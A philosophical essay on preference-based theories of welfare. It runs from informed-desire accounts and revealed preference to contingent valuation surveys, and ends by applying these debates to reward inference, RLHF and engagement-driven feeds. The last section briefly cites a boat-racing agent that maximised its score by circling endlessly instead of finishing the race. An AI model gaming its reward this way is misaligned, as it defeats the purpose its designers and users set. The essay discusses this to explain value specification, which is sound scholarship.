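Gwern's outline also reports replies from Stephen Campbell and Anton Tupa. Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Tupa thinks an adviser could know what a life is like without taking the point of view of the person living it. These replies seem reasonable, because a theory of welfare need not rank every pair of lives. If some well-informed versions of a woman would choose the convent and others the nightclub, perhaps neither life is better for her.

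A more serious problem than imprecision is explaining why the informed self's preferences should count. Don Loeb objected that this self would differ so much from the actual person that its motives, even its motives *for* her, might have nothing to do with her good. Connie Rosati doubted that the actual person would have to recognise its judgements as authoritative.

Lonnie can easily answer both of them, because Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, and Lonnie would want to know that too. But suppose Agnes-Plus comes out of a million possible lives wanting Agnes to take the tablet. She can't tell Agnes any new fact about the pain. She has only stopped admiring people who bear it. Agnes might reply that a million lives have made her adviser soft, much as a long war can make a soldier hard. The adviser's authority is therefore weakest in disagreements about values, which is where we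 needed her help.

### Why should a subjectivist idealize?

David Enoch's 2005 article *Why Idealize?* raised the more basic question of why we should improve our wants before consulting them, if wanting things is what makes them good for us. By comparison, it makes sense to check the battery in your watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were, by definition, whatever your watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and you would have no reason to replace it. Enoch suspected that people who improve their wants first are treating desire as an instrument for detecting a good that already exists.

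Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out the other reasons for idealizing that Enoch considered. One is that idealizing leads to more plausible verdicts about particular cases. Enoch answered that many theories could be adjusted to give the same verdicts, so a theorist needs some further reason to choose this one. Another is that people try to learn more when they aren't sure what would be good for them. Enoch thought the best explanation was that they believe in values independent of their desires. He conceded that theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value are in a better position, and Sobel points out that many of Enoch's targets had done so.

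Railton partly agrees with Enoch. He compares the adviser to a physicist who judges that a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The laws of physics and the state of the sample determine that chance, and the physicist's judgement only reflects it. In the same way, Railton says, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear liquids good for him, and what Lonnie-Plus wants for him reflects those facts. This explains why an adviser needs good information. But we still pick out the relevant facts by asking which of them would lead the adviser to want something for the person being advised. In Agnes's case, one of those facts is her conviction that suffering is noble.

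Sobel answers Enoch with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour a person likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between spoonfuls, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These steps are meant to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and we can justify them all without knowing which flavour she will prefer or believing that one of them is the correct favourite. So idealizing does reveal existing facts, as Enoch suspected, but they are facts about what the options are like, and they don't determine which option is good for her.

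On Sobel's view, accuracy matters because a desire based on a false picture isn't fully a desire for the thing itself. He mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She is drawn to the marriage she imagines, which she won't get. If she marries him, she could sensibly say later that it wasn't what she really wanted.

Enoch had also argued that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because only these connect a person's good to the person she already is. Sobel replies that nobody feels alienated from butter pecan ice cream just because they haven't tried it. Similarly, it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask local people about restaurants because their advice might change what he wanted. Enoch rejected Sobel's answer in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel still regards informed desire accounts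 as the most plausible available, although he retains his earlier doubts about full information.

Sobel's reply succeeds for ice cream and for Greta's drink, but its implications for Agnes are less clear. Part of what she has in mind when she wants to bear the pain is that bearing it is noble. If bearing it isn't noble, she wants it as she falsely imagines it, and Sobel's reasoning suggests that she doesn't really want the thing itself. He counts only non-evaluative facts about what an option would be like. That restriction is natural for ice cream, which has no further merit to be wrong about. But a novelist who discovered that her book was worthless might also say that it wasn't what she had really wanted. So a subjectivist must either explain why errors about flavour discredit a desire when errors about merit do not, or let the adviser know about merit and so accept facts about value that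 most subjectivists hoped to do without.

### Fumagalli's more modest conditions

Fumagalli defends informed preferences but regards ideal ones as untenable. He requires accurate information about the available options and reasonably consistent preferences. The main test of consistency is *transitivity*, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Both conditions come in degrees, and he allows the standard to vary with the person and the choice. This avoids most of the problem with first kisses, because a woman can compare two job offers without having lived every possible life.

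He replies to five objections:

1. *Inner rational agents.* Robert Sugden and other critics see no reason to think that a consistent set of preferences lies hidden beneath each person's erratic choices. Fumagalli replies that a theorist need not assume one. On a method devised by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, for instance, one option counts as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when she could have the first.
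2. *Unfeasible reconstruction.* Even if people have informed preferences, economists may have no reliable way to discover them. Fumagalli replies that they can often work from the choices that do fit together, or settle for a range. If a man would pay £12 for a ticket described in one way and £18 for the same ticket described in another, they can place its value to him between those figures.
3. *Dubious normative commitments.* The fact that a well-informed person prefers something doesn't make it good for her.
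4. *Conceptual ambiguity.* Some writers use "preference" for a pattern of choices and others for a mental attitude. Fumagalli replies that different conceptions suit different purposes, and that his two conditions already exclude some of them.
5. *Conceptual replacement.* Economists should look behind preferences to more basic attitudes, such as desires. Fumagalli replies that theorists who do so disagree about which desires are basic and which ones count, so the change wouldn't avoid the difficulties.

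Agnes's refusal falls under the third objection. Kraut and Hausman both raise it, and Hausman describes it as a gap between working out what people would prefer if they were informed and working out what is good for them. Fumagalli gives two replies.

The first distinguishes *fundamental* from *intermediate* constituents of welfare. Friendship may be part of a woman's welfare, and not just a means to it, because she has an informed preference for friendship. In that case preference satisfaction is the fundamental constituent and friendship an intermediate one. A preference theorist can therefore agree that many things are good for people without having to list them all. This is correct, but it shows only that the theory is consistent with a variety of goods. An objective list theorist could reverse the order and say that satisfying a preference benefits the woman only when it is a preference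 for something like friendship. We can't determine from the distinction which of them is right.

In his second reply, Fumagalli argues that we can plausibly regard satisfying well-informed, consistent preferences as constituting welfare. He grants that philosophers dispute some cases, including preferences for worthless things and preferences to be badly off, but notes that many cases are undisputed and that every rival theory has disputed cases too. In an undisputed case, such as a woman who wants her health, has it and enjoys it, hedonists, list theorists and preference theorists all agree that she is well off. We can choose between their explanations only by looking at disputed cases like Agnes's, and Fumagalli leaves preference theorists free to disagree about those.

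His positive evidence is that satisfying informed and consistent preferences "tends to yield individuals higher welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying other preferences. He supports this partly by pointing out that people with intransitive preferences can be led into a sure loss. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. If she starts with A, she may pay £1 to swap it for C, another £1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She then has A again and £3 less. A preference theorist can call this a loss without assuming anything about what is good for her, because she would rather have kept the money.

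So the argument about transitivity isn't circular, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Fumagalli needs. It shows that inconsistent preferences interfere with one another, which doesn't establish that getting what one consistently prefers is a benefit. Agnes prefers nobility to comfort, comfort to money, and nobility to money, so nobody can exploit her in this way.

A further question is whether we can state the two conditions without assuming what is good for people. Transitivity is a matter of logical form, but to apply it we need to know when two options are the same. In an example adapted from John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to climbing a mountain. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because turning down a climb would be cowardly. His preferences are intransitive if staying at home is a single option, but they need not be if "staying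 at home after refusing a climb" is a separate option. To choose between these descriptions, we have to decide whether it makes sense for him to care about cowardice, which is a value judgement, although not yet one about his welfare.

The information condition is harder to state without value judgements. Requiring a person to have no false beliefs about her options would be neutral, but nobody fully meets that standard. Fumagalli doesn't require it, so he needs to say which errors matter. A patient deciding about an operation needs to know the survival rate but not the surgeon's middle name. Defining a relevant fact as one that would change her preference would also cover a photograph of the operation, if seeing it changed her preference by disgusting her. If we think the survival rate improves her judgement and the photograph distorts it, we are probably assuming that staying alive matters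 more to her good than avoiding disgust.

Fumagalli comes close to admitting this when he writes that attempts to reconstruct informed preferences typically depend on evaluative assumptions about welfare. He attributes this dependence to the concept of welfare, which is partly evaluative on any theory, not to a defect in his account. That may be right, but it gives up the freedom from value judgements that Sidgwick saw as an attraction of such definitions. If we state Fumagalli's conditions strictly enough to keep value judgements out, Greta's preference fails them and Agnes's passes. To exclude Agnes's preference too, we would have to add that needless pain is bad for her.

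## Should preferences be treated as evidence of welfare instead?

Fumagalli has this difficulty because he wants satisfied preferences to *constitute* welfare, so he must say which preferences qualify. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson treat preferences only as *evidence* of welfare. On their view, Agnes's refusal of the tablet may be evidence of what is good for her, but it doesn't make anything good for her. They are partly responding to how broadly economists use the word "preference", which on Hausman's account covers much more than a person's view of her own good.

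### What economists mean by "preference"

Suppose Nadia would much rather go swimming on Saturday, but she helps her brother move house because she promised to. In everyday English, she prefers swimming. An economist would say she prefers helping her brother, since she chose to help when she could have gone swimming. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls the everyday ranking an *overall* evaluation, which competes with other considerations such as duty. The economist's ranking is a *total* comparative evaluation, which covers everything the person takes to bear on her choice.

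Hausman bases this interpretation on five axioms, although economists usually state only the first two:

1. *Completeness.* Given any two alternatives, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* Her preferences are transitive, as Fumagalli also requires.
3. *Context independence.* Her ranking of A and B doesn't depend on the context or on what else is available.
4. *Stability.* Her ranking stays much the same during the period that economists want to explain.
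5. *Choice determination.* She never chooses an alternative when she knows she could have one that she prefers.

Nobody satisfies all five perfectly. Hausman regards them as exaggerations that do little harm in the right setting, such as a buyer's choice among the few cars on her shortlist.

The third axiom requires very detailed alternatives. Whether Jack wants one scoop of ice cream or two depends on how much he had for dinner, whether he is on a diet and whether he is wearing his good suit. Strictly speaking, then, he has preferences only between complete states of the world, which may differ by just a scoop of ice cream.

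The fifth axiom requires Nadia's preference ranking to include moral considerations that affect her choices. Suppose we leave her promise out of the ranking, so that swimming comes first. She knows that the pool is open, so the axiom implies that she will go swimming, but she helps her brother instead. For the axiom to hold, her ranking must already take the promise into account and put helping him first. It must also take into account anything else that influences her choice, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

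The axioms don't restrict what people can prefer. Hausman notes that someone who consistently sought pain and suffering could satisfy them, so Agnes can too. People can also prefer something without believing that it is better for them. In another of his examples, Abigail wants the Republicans to win back the Senate while correctly believing that the result won't affect her interests. Parts of a total ranking may also rest on a whim.

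Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, explains why a preference theorist can't keep duty out by using the everyday meaning of "preference". If Nadia's welfare depended on her everyday preferences, keeping a promise would make her worse off every time she would rather do something else. Doing the right thing can be bad for a person, but surely not that reliably. Hausman therefore thinks that anyone who defines welfare by preferences should use total rankings. But if we treat whatever comes first in Nadia's total ranking as best for her, the problem of self-sacrifice returns.

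We could instead define a preference as a ranking by expected benefit to oneself. People's preferences would then match their welfare whenever their expectations were correct, but only because the definition already refers to welfare. Hausman concludes that satisfying preferences doesn't constitute welfare, no matter how well informed and rational they are.

### Do preferences have to be judgements?

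In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) denies that economists' preferences are total comparative evaluations. To rank every alternative consistently, a person would have to weigh an enormous number of considerations. Angner argues that cognitive science has more or less refuted the idea that people form preferences this way. He adds that leading economists after the Second World War took preferences as given and refused to explain their origin. In his view, economists can use the concept without defining it explicitly.

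Hausman replies that Angner has read too much into the word "evaluation", though he admits that some of his own wording encouraged this. He uses it to mean only a ranking that influences choice, whether the ranking comes from reflection, habit or fear. He agrees that nobody could do all the weighing that complete rankings would require, which is why he calls them an idealization. He thinks the postwar economists misunderstood their own practice, which requires preferences to be states of mind.

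This reply answers Angner, but it makes total rankings look even less like a measure of welfare. If they include whatever moves a person to act, they include Jack's craving on the days he smokes as well as Nadia's promise. Such a ranking may contain value judgements, tastes and compulsions, and we can't tell from the ranking which of them put an option at the top.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) objects to treating preferences as states of mind. It defends a version of Samuelson's proposal to define preferences by choices, including choices that a person would make if she had the chance. Critics usually object that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example from Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony behave the same way despite having different preferences. Both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli, which Vincent prefers to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly thinks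 it is closed.

Thoma answers that we should describe the options as each man saw them. Vincent chose Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, while Tony chose it believing that he couldn't go to Vesuvio. Describing their options this way requires knowing something about their minds, but she argues that the preference itself can still consist in what they choose. She has also argued that ordinary preferences, such as one for coffee over tea, are too coarse to satisfy the third axiom. Someone might choose coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting.

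Hausman has several replies:

- Ignoring the context is an idealization, and people's actual choices are no more fine-grained than their states of mind.
- If Vincent and Tony made different choices, we can no longer find out what someone chose by watching him.
- How a woman voted last time helps to predict her vote between two new candidates only because it is evidence of which policies and personalities she prefers. She can't choose who wins, so her preference about that isn't a choice.
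- To say what someone *would* choose in a situation she has never faced is to attribute to her a disposition that depends on what she would believe, and Hausman counts that as a mental preference.

Beck (2024) also argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that the recent defences of the theory fail. But even if Thoma is right, a person's preference ranking still reflects her moral commitments. Nadia chose to help her brother, so on Thoma's view she preferred to help him, but we still can't tell from her choice whether helping him was good for her.

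### Preferences as indicators

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, are trying to rescue *cost-benefit analysis*. Economists who use this method ask how much people would pay for the effects of a policy, and treat the total as a measure of how much it would benefit them. The method seems to assume that welfare is preference satisfaction. Hausman and McPherson reject that assumption, because people's preferences aren't always self-interested, and because a self-interested person with false beliefs can prefer what is worse for her. But they think the method needs only a weaker claim, that a person's preferences are a reliable indicator of what is good for her when two conditions hold:

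- she is concerned with her own interests, and
- she is a reasonably good judge of what will serve them.

Nadia probably meets both conditions when she buys a mattress. She fails the first when she helps her brother, and Desdemona fails it when she divides the cake. Ron fails the second when he asks for the drug that won't cure his pneumonia.

For Hausman and McPherson, people's judgements about their own good are what make their preferences worth consulting, much as we ask a witness what happened because she saw it. The same judgements are awkward for theorists who want preferences to explain a person's good, because they seem to presuppose it. The evidential view also has an easy answer to Enoch's question about why we should correct preferences before relying on them. If preferences are instruments for detecting a person's good, it makes sense to check first that they work properly.

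Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or at least the best we have. This is hard to do without a theory of welfare. We can test a thermometer in boiling water because we have another way of knowing how hot the water is. To test preferences, we would need another way of knowing how well off people are, and hedonists and objective list theorists would suggest different ones. Agnes meets the first condition because she is trying to make her own life better. But a hedonist will think she is a poor judge of her own good, while someone who believes that noble suffering enriches a life may think she is a good one.

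According to Fumagalli, Hausman answers that economists don't have to wait for a satisfactory theory of welfare. They already know that health, happiness and enjoyment generally contribute to welfare, and they can use this knowledge to judge when preferences are good evidence of it. That seems right for preferences about mattresses. Fumagalli replies that it doesn't help in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree. He adds that people often don't meet the conditions, as Hausman admits, and that the evidential view then gives economists little idea of what a preference indicates.

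A preference theorist can claim the advantage of not having to show that satisfying an informed preference indicates a benefit, because on her account it is one. But economists observe only choices and survey answers, and must infer what people would prefer if they were better informed. So choices are only evidence of welfare for the preference theorist too. She can sometimes test the inference by giving people the information and seeing whether they change their minds, as Greta would after reading the laboratory report. Agnes's preference would pass this test, because she would still refuse the tablet, but a critic who thinks the tablet would be good for her won't accept this as a test of her welfare.

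Sarch also suggests that preferences might be the best available evidence. This is a lower standard, because preferences would only have to be better evidence than the alternatives. Hausman had already argued in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010) that economists are better off measuring welfare by preference satisfaction than by happiness.

### Choosing what would make one happier

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) investigated how often people expect to choose the option they think would make them happier. They surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. Each respondent read one or more of 13 hypothetical choices. One was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours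 of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but left time for only six. The researchers asked which option people thought they would choose, and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Most respondents answered both questions.

The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, but much less often in some scenarios. The table gives percentages of respondents. The Cornell figures leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

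| First option or second option | Group | Same answer to both questions | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Cornell | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| More sleep or more income | Denver | 87 | 12 | 1 |
| More sleep or more income | Cornell | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Family visit or money | Cornell | 83 | 12 | 5 |
| Concert or duty | Denver | 81 | 7 | 12 |
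| Concert or birthday | Cornell | 78 | 15 | 7 |
| Selective college or more social one | Cornell | 75 | 3 | 22 |
| Following an interest or a practical career | Cornell | 62 | 35 | 3 |

The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method. Benjamin and colleagues expected the two answers to agree when only enjoyment was at stake, and they nearly always did. The disagreements in the other scenarios mostly went in one direction. In every scenario that offered more money, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier.

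If moral commitment were the main reason people choose against their own happiness, many people should pick the "right" option even when they expect to enjoy the other one more. Two scenarios that offered a choice between something fun and something people might think they ought to do gave mixed results. At Cornell, more people chose a birthday over a concert they expected to make them happier than did the reverse. In Denver, it was more common to choose the concert while expecting to be happier doing one's duty.

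To find out what else mattered, the researchers asked the students to compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices, the other 11 aspects alone explained 21 per cent, and all 12 together explained 41 per cent. After happiness, the aspects that mattered most were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. The 11 other aspects mattered more in important decisions. For the choice between an interest and a career, adding them raised the explained variation from 24 to 37 per cent.

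The choices were hypothetical, and some of the disagreement came from asking people both questions. When each person answered only one, the average gap between the proportions favouring an option fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. The main results held up when the researchers surveyed 230 of the students twice to correct for random error.

The psychologist Christopher Hsee has interpreted similar results as mistakes in choosing. But only 7 per cent of the students said that any such choices they had made were mistakes, although 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Many said they were putting the happiness of family or friends ahead of their own, or giving up short-lived happiness for a long-term goal such as a successful career. Preferences of the first kind fail Hausman and McPherson's self-interest condition. Those of the second kind may meet it, because a successful career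 can be part of a person's own good.

A hedonist could therefore count every disagreement as a case where choice is poor evidence of welfare, while a preference theorist could say the same of happiness. This is Sarch's difficulty again, because we can't use the survey to judge how reliable either measure is unless we already know what welfare is. Even the 83 per cent agreement only modestly supports the evidential view, because both answers came from the same person's expectations. If she was wrong about what a job would be like, the mistake could easily affect both.

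### What is a forest worth to someone who will never see it?

Economists also rely on hypothetical answers when they value things that are not bought and sold. In a *contingent valuation* survey, they describe a change, such as cleaner rivers or a protected forest, and ask people how much they would pay for it. The US Environmental Protection Agency has used such surveys to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act.

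Suppose Helen, who lives in Ohio, says she would pay $40 to save a forest in Alaska from logging, and a million other households say the same. Logging would bring in $30 million, so a simple cost-benefit analysis favours the forest, by $40 million to $30 million. But Helen expects only $15 worth of enjoyment from knowing the forest is there, and offers the other $25 because she thinks destroying it would be wrong. If the other households have the same reasons, the benefit to the respondents is only $15 million, and on welfare alone the analysis favours logging.

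In the 1980s, the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that questions like this confuse people's roles as consumers and as citizens. He wrote that he pursues his own goals as a consumer, but as a citizen is "concerned with the public interest" rather than his own. On this view, when Helen says the forest ought to stand, she is making a claim about what the whole community should do. Other people can dispute it, and she should be willing to listen and give reasons. Adding up what people would pay doesn't test whether she is right, just as asking jurors what they would pay for each verdict wouldn't test whether a defendant was guilty.

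Sagoff's distinction fits Hausman's account of preferences well. Helen's $40 reflects her total ranking, which includes her moral views, so it may be a good measure of her preference. But it is poor evidence of her welfare, because she wasn't thinking only of herself. The economists Russell Blamey, Mick Common and John Quiggin drew a similar conclusion in 1995. According to Rolfe and Bennett, in *Respondents to Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the three economists held that citizens' answers violate the economic assumptions behind the surveys, which makes the results problematic to use in cost-benefit analysis.

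#### Buying moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, proposed instead that people who answer these surveys are offering to buy the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. They had found an *embedding effect*, in which the amount people offer for something depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of something larger. For example, people might offer much more for one lake when it is the only one in the survey than when they first price all the lakes in the province and then divide up the total. They also found that other people's ratings of how satisfying it would be to contribute to different causes predicted fairly well how those causes would rank by willingness to pay.

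This explanation differs from Sagoff's in what it implies about welfare. If Helen is buying moral satisfaction, she expects to benefit, much as Omar did when he gave to famine relief to feel better. But the benefit comes from contributing, so she wouldn't get it if the government saved the forest without asking her for anything. Her $40 would then be evidence of what giving is worth to her, and economists would be wrong to count it as the value of the forest. If she is instead answering as a citizen, she should be just as glad for the government to save the forest without her.

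Later work by Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists suggests that many answers express a general attitude. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), he and his co-authors asked people what they would pay to deal with threats to health or the environment. Average offers for 16 issues closely matched other measures of attitude, including ratings of how important each threat was. People also offered somewhat more when humans had caused the harm than when nature had. Who caused the harm matters for assigning blame, but it is hard to see why cleaning up a river would benefit Helen more if a factory had polluted it than if a volcano had.

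Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, compare survey answers about willingness to pay for public goods to the punitive damages that jurors set. In both cases, they argue, people express an attitude in dollars. This would explain why the amounts vary so much from person to person, and why they hardly change when the quantity of the good does. Someone who is upset about dying seabirds may name a similar sum whether the survey mentions thousands of birds or hundreds of thousands. If so, the sum can't be a good measure of how much she would benefit from saving them.

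How a survey describes the payment also seems to matter. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994), in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, tested a psychological model of altruism, in which people help because they feel morally obliged to. The model explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the survey described the payment as a tax. So the wording may affect how much a person's answer reflects moral obligation.

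#### The economists' reply

Defenders of the surveys think the critics have exaggerated. *Contingent Valuation*, a review of the evidence by Richard Carson and other economists, concludes that the literature doesn't generally support the claim that the findings conflict with economic theory. Economists can also reply that their theory doesn't assume people are selfish. A person can care about forests or other people, and her preferences will still determine what she is willing to pay.

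Curtis and McConnell (2002), in *The citizen versus consumer hypothesis*, make this argument with data. They accept that both Sagoff's citizen and an altruistic consumer could explain why people pay for public goods, but they think the difference matters only if it affects how much people would pay. In an American deer-control survey, they found no difference in willingness to pay between people who professed altruistic or "citizen" motives and everyone else.

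This result is reassuring for someone who wants to predict how much people will pay, but it doesn't help to measure welfare. Suppose one man offers $20 because deer eat his roses, and his neighbour, who has no garden, offers $20 because she thinks the town should prevent road accidents. Only the man's offer is an estimate of his own gain. If she is thinking of the drivers, and they have already said what safer roads are worth to them, adding her $20 also counts part of their benefit twice, just as Desdemona's ranking double-counted Iago's appetite. Because the two amounts are the same, economists can't use them to tell which answers to exclude.

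If the neighbour would pay $20 for fewer deer, then fewer deer are worth $20 to her, whatever her motive, as long as "worth" refers only to her total ranking. But then we can't tell from the $20 whether she would be better off with fewer deer, which is what Hausman and McPherson wanted to infer from preferences. To find out, surveyors would have to ask her separately how the deer affect her own life and what she thinks the town should do.

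## What goes wrong when an artificial agent maximises an objective inferred from preferences?

An artificial agent that misreads a preference may act on the mistake at once, for millions of users, whereas an economist who misreads a survey answer produces a wrong estimate that other people can question before anyone acts on it. Developers therefore have to decide what a preference is evidence of, and they usually have to express that decision as a formula.

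*Value specification* is the task of stating or inferring an objective for an artificial agent that captures what people have reason to want from it. The objective often takes the form of a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and designers build or train the agent to make that number as large as possible. A good reward function is hard to write by hand. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, mentions an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent scored highly by circling endlessly and never finished the race.

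Many researchers therefore try to infer the reward function from people's choices or ratings. This raises the same difficulties that preference theorists and economists have with loaded and compulsive preferences.

### Fitting a reward to choices

The standard method assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose the option with the higher reward but sometimes don't. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual formula, on which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. For two options A and B, the odds are:

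*P*(A) ÷ *P*(B) = exp[*R*(A) − *R*(B)]

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the gap between the two rewards:

*R*(A) − *R*(B) = ln[*P*(A) ÷ *P*(B)]

Suppose Tess has an hour free each evening. She opens a compulsive video feed on 80 per cent of evenings and a book on 20 per cent. The odds are 4 to 1, so the feed's inferred reward is higher than the book's by ln 4, or about 1.39. An agent that maximises this reward will suggest the feed every evening, because the feed's reward is always higher, even though Tess chooses the book one evening in five.

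Now suppose the designers ask Tess on Sunday mornings how she would like to spend a free evening. On reflection she picks the book 90 per cent of the time, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the book's inferred reward is higher by ln 9, or about 2.20. An agent that maximises *this* reward will suggest the book every evening.

The lead of 2.20 is larger than the lead of 1.39 because her Sunday answers are more consistent than her evening choices, which doesn't show that the book is better for her. Pooling the data doesn't help either, because the result depends on how often the designers asked her. If they combine 100 evenings with 100 answers, the book wins by 110 choices to 90. With only 10 answers, the feed wins by 81 to 29.

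The designers need a view about what is good for Tess to decide which data to use, because the formula is compatible with both Harsanyi's view and Heathwood's. Harsanyi would count her considered ranking, as he did for Jack the smoker. Heathwood would ask whether the feed genuinely appeals to her in the evening, since she might be "wanting" it without liking it.

The full formula makes the problem worse, because it multiplies the rewards by a number, β, that represents how reliably the person chooses what is best by her own standards. I have set β at 1. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is negative, she tends to choose what is worse. With β at −1, Tess's evenings imply that the *book* has the higher reward by 1.39 and she is systematically choosing against it. This fits her evenings exactly as well as β = 1 does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a general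 preference for simpler explanations can't rule out such hypotheses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest ruling them out by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An agent that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought, which favours Tess's Sunday answers. They acknowledge that the assumption's appeal is partly normative, because it lets us see people as rational creatures who make forgivable mistakes. That seems a reasonable way to interpret Tess, but the designers would adopt it partly because they think her reflective self deserves more authority.

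### A duty recorded as a benefit

Suppose Nadia spends three out of four free Saturdays helping relatives and the other swimming. An agent that manages her calendar infers that the reward for helping exceeds the reward for swimming by ln 3, or about 1.10. This difference may accurately measure her total comparative evaluation, which includes everything that bears on her choice. But if the designers treat reward as a measure of her welfare, the agent will conclude that she benefits more from carrying her brother's boxes than from the swim she was longing for, and it might then look for more relatives for her to help.

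The agent may also misunderstand Nadia's commitments. She helped because she had promised to, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the usual kind of reward function can't easily represent this. It scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, so unless the designers include the promise in their description of the moment, the function can't distinguish helping because she promised from helping because she enjoys heavy lifting.

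### A dispute recorded as a mild taste

Developers of chatbots use the same formula in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the model to produce answers that score highly on it.

Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. One answer urges honesty and the other advises the user to stay out of it. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the first answer and 40 prefer the second, and all of them are certain. The fitted gap between the answers is ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. The developers would get the same figure from 100 raters who hardly cared but each leaned slightly towards the first answer, so they could not use the data to distinguish a moral dispute from a slight shared preference.

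In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preference models make disagreements about values look like differences in taste. People who disagree about honesty can give each other reasons, and some may change their minds, but the preference comparisons contain none of those reasons. A model trained to maximise the reward then learns to urge honesty every time, which hides the disagreement altogether.

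The winning answer can also depend on which other answers the raters see. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers have shown that fitting one reward function to many people's comparisons amounts to a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which gives an option one point each time a rater ranks it above another option. Suppose the developers add a third answer, which advises speaking to the husband first. The 60 raters rank honesty first, staying out second and speaking to the husband third. The other 40 rank staying out first, speaking to the husband second and honesty third.

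| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge honesty | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Stay out of it | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Speak to the husband | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Staying out now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about honesty and nobody's favourite is the new answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when raters judge whether an answer is harmful, developers might instead give priority to the people it could harm most, who are often better informed about the harm. This is plausible for insults aimed at a minority, but for the question about the affair, developers would first have to decide whether the deceived wife or the user with a friendship to lose has more at stake.

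### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have tested something like Tess's case on a huge scale, since they rank posts largely by predicting how users will react to them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement. Users whose impulses conflict with what they actually want may have long sessions that do them very little good. Some changes to the content raise both engagement and happiness, while others raise engagement but make users less happy, and the platform can't tell from engagement alone which kind of change it has made.

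In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the top ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted more like each one.

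Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets lower than the recent ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So engagement was a poor guide to what users said they wanted from political tweets, though not to what they said they wanted from tweets in general.

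The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's considered answers can therefore express partisan loyalty as well as good judgement. The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with a larger supply might do better.

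In a smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans one minute to react to eight posts. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers kept people who had engaged with low-quality news but given it at most one coin, and dropped four who showed no such gap, so we can't use the study to estimate how common the gap is.

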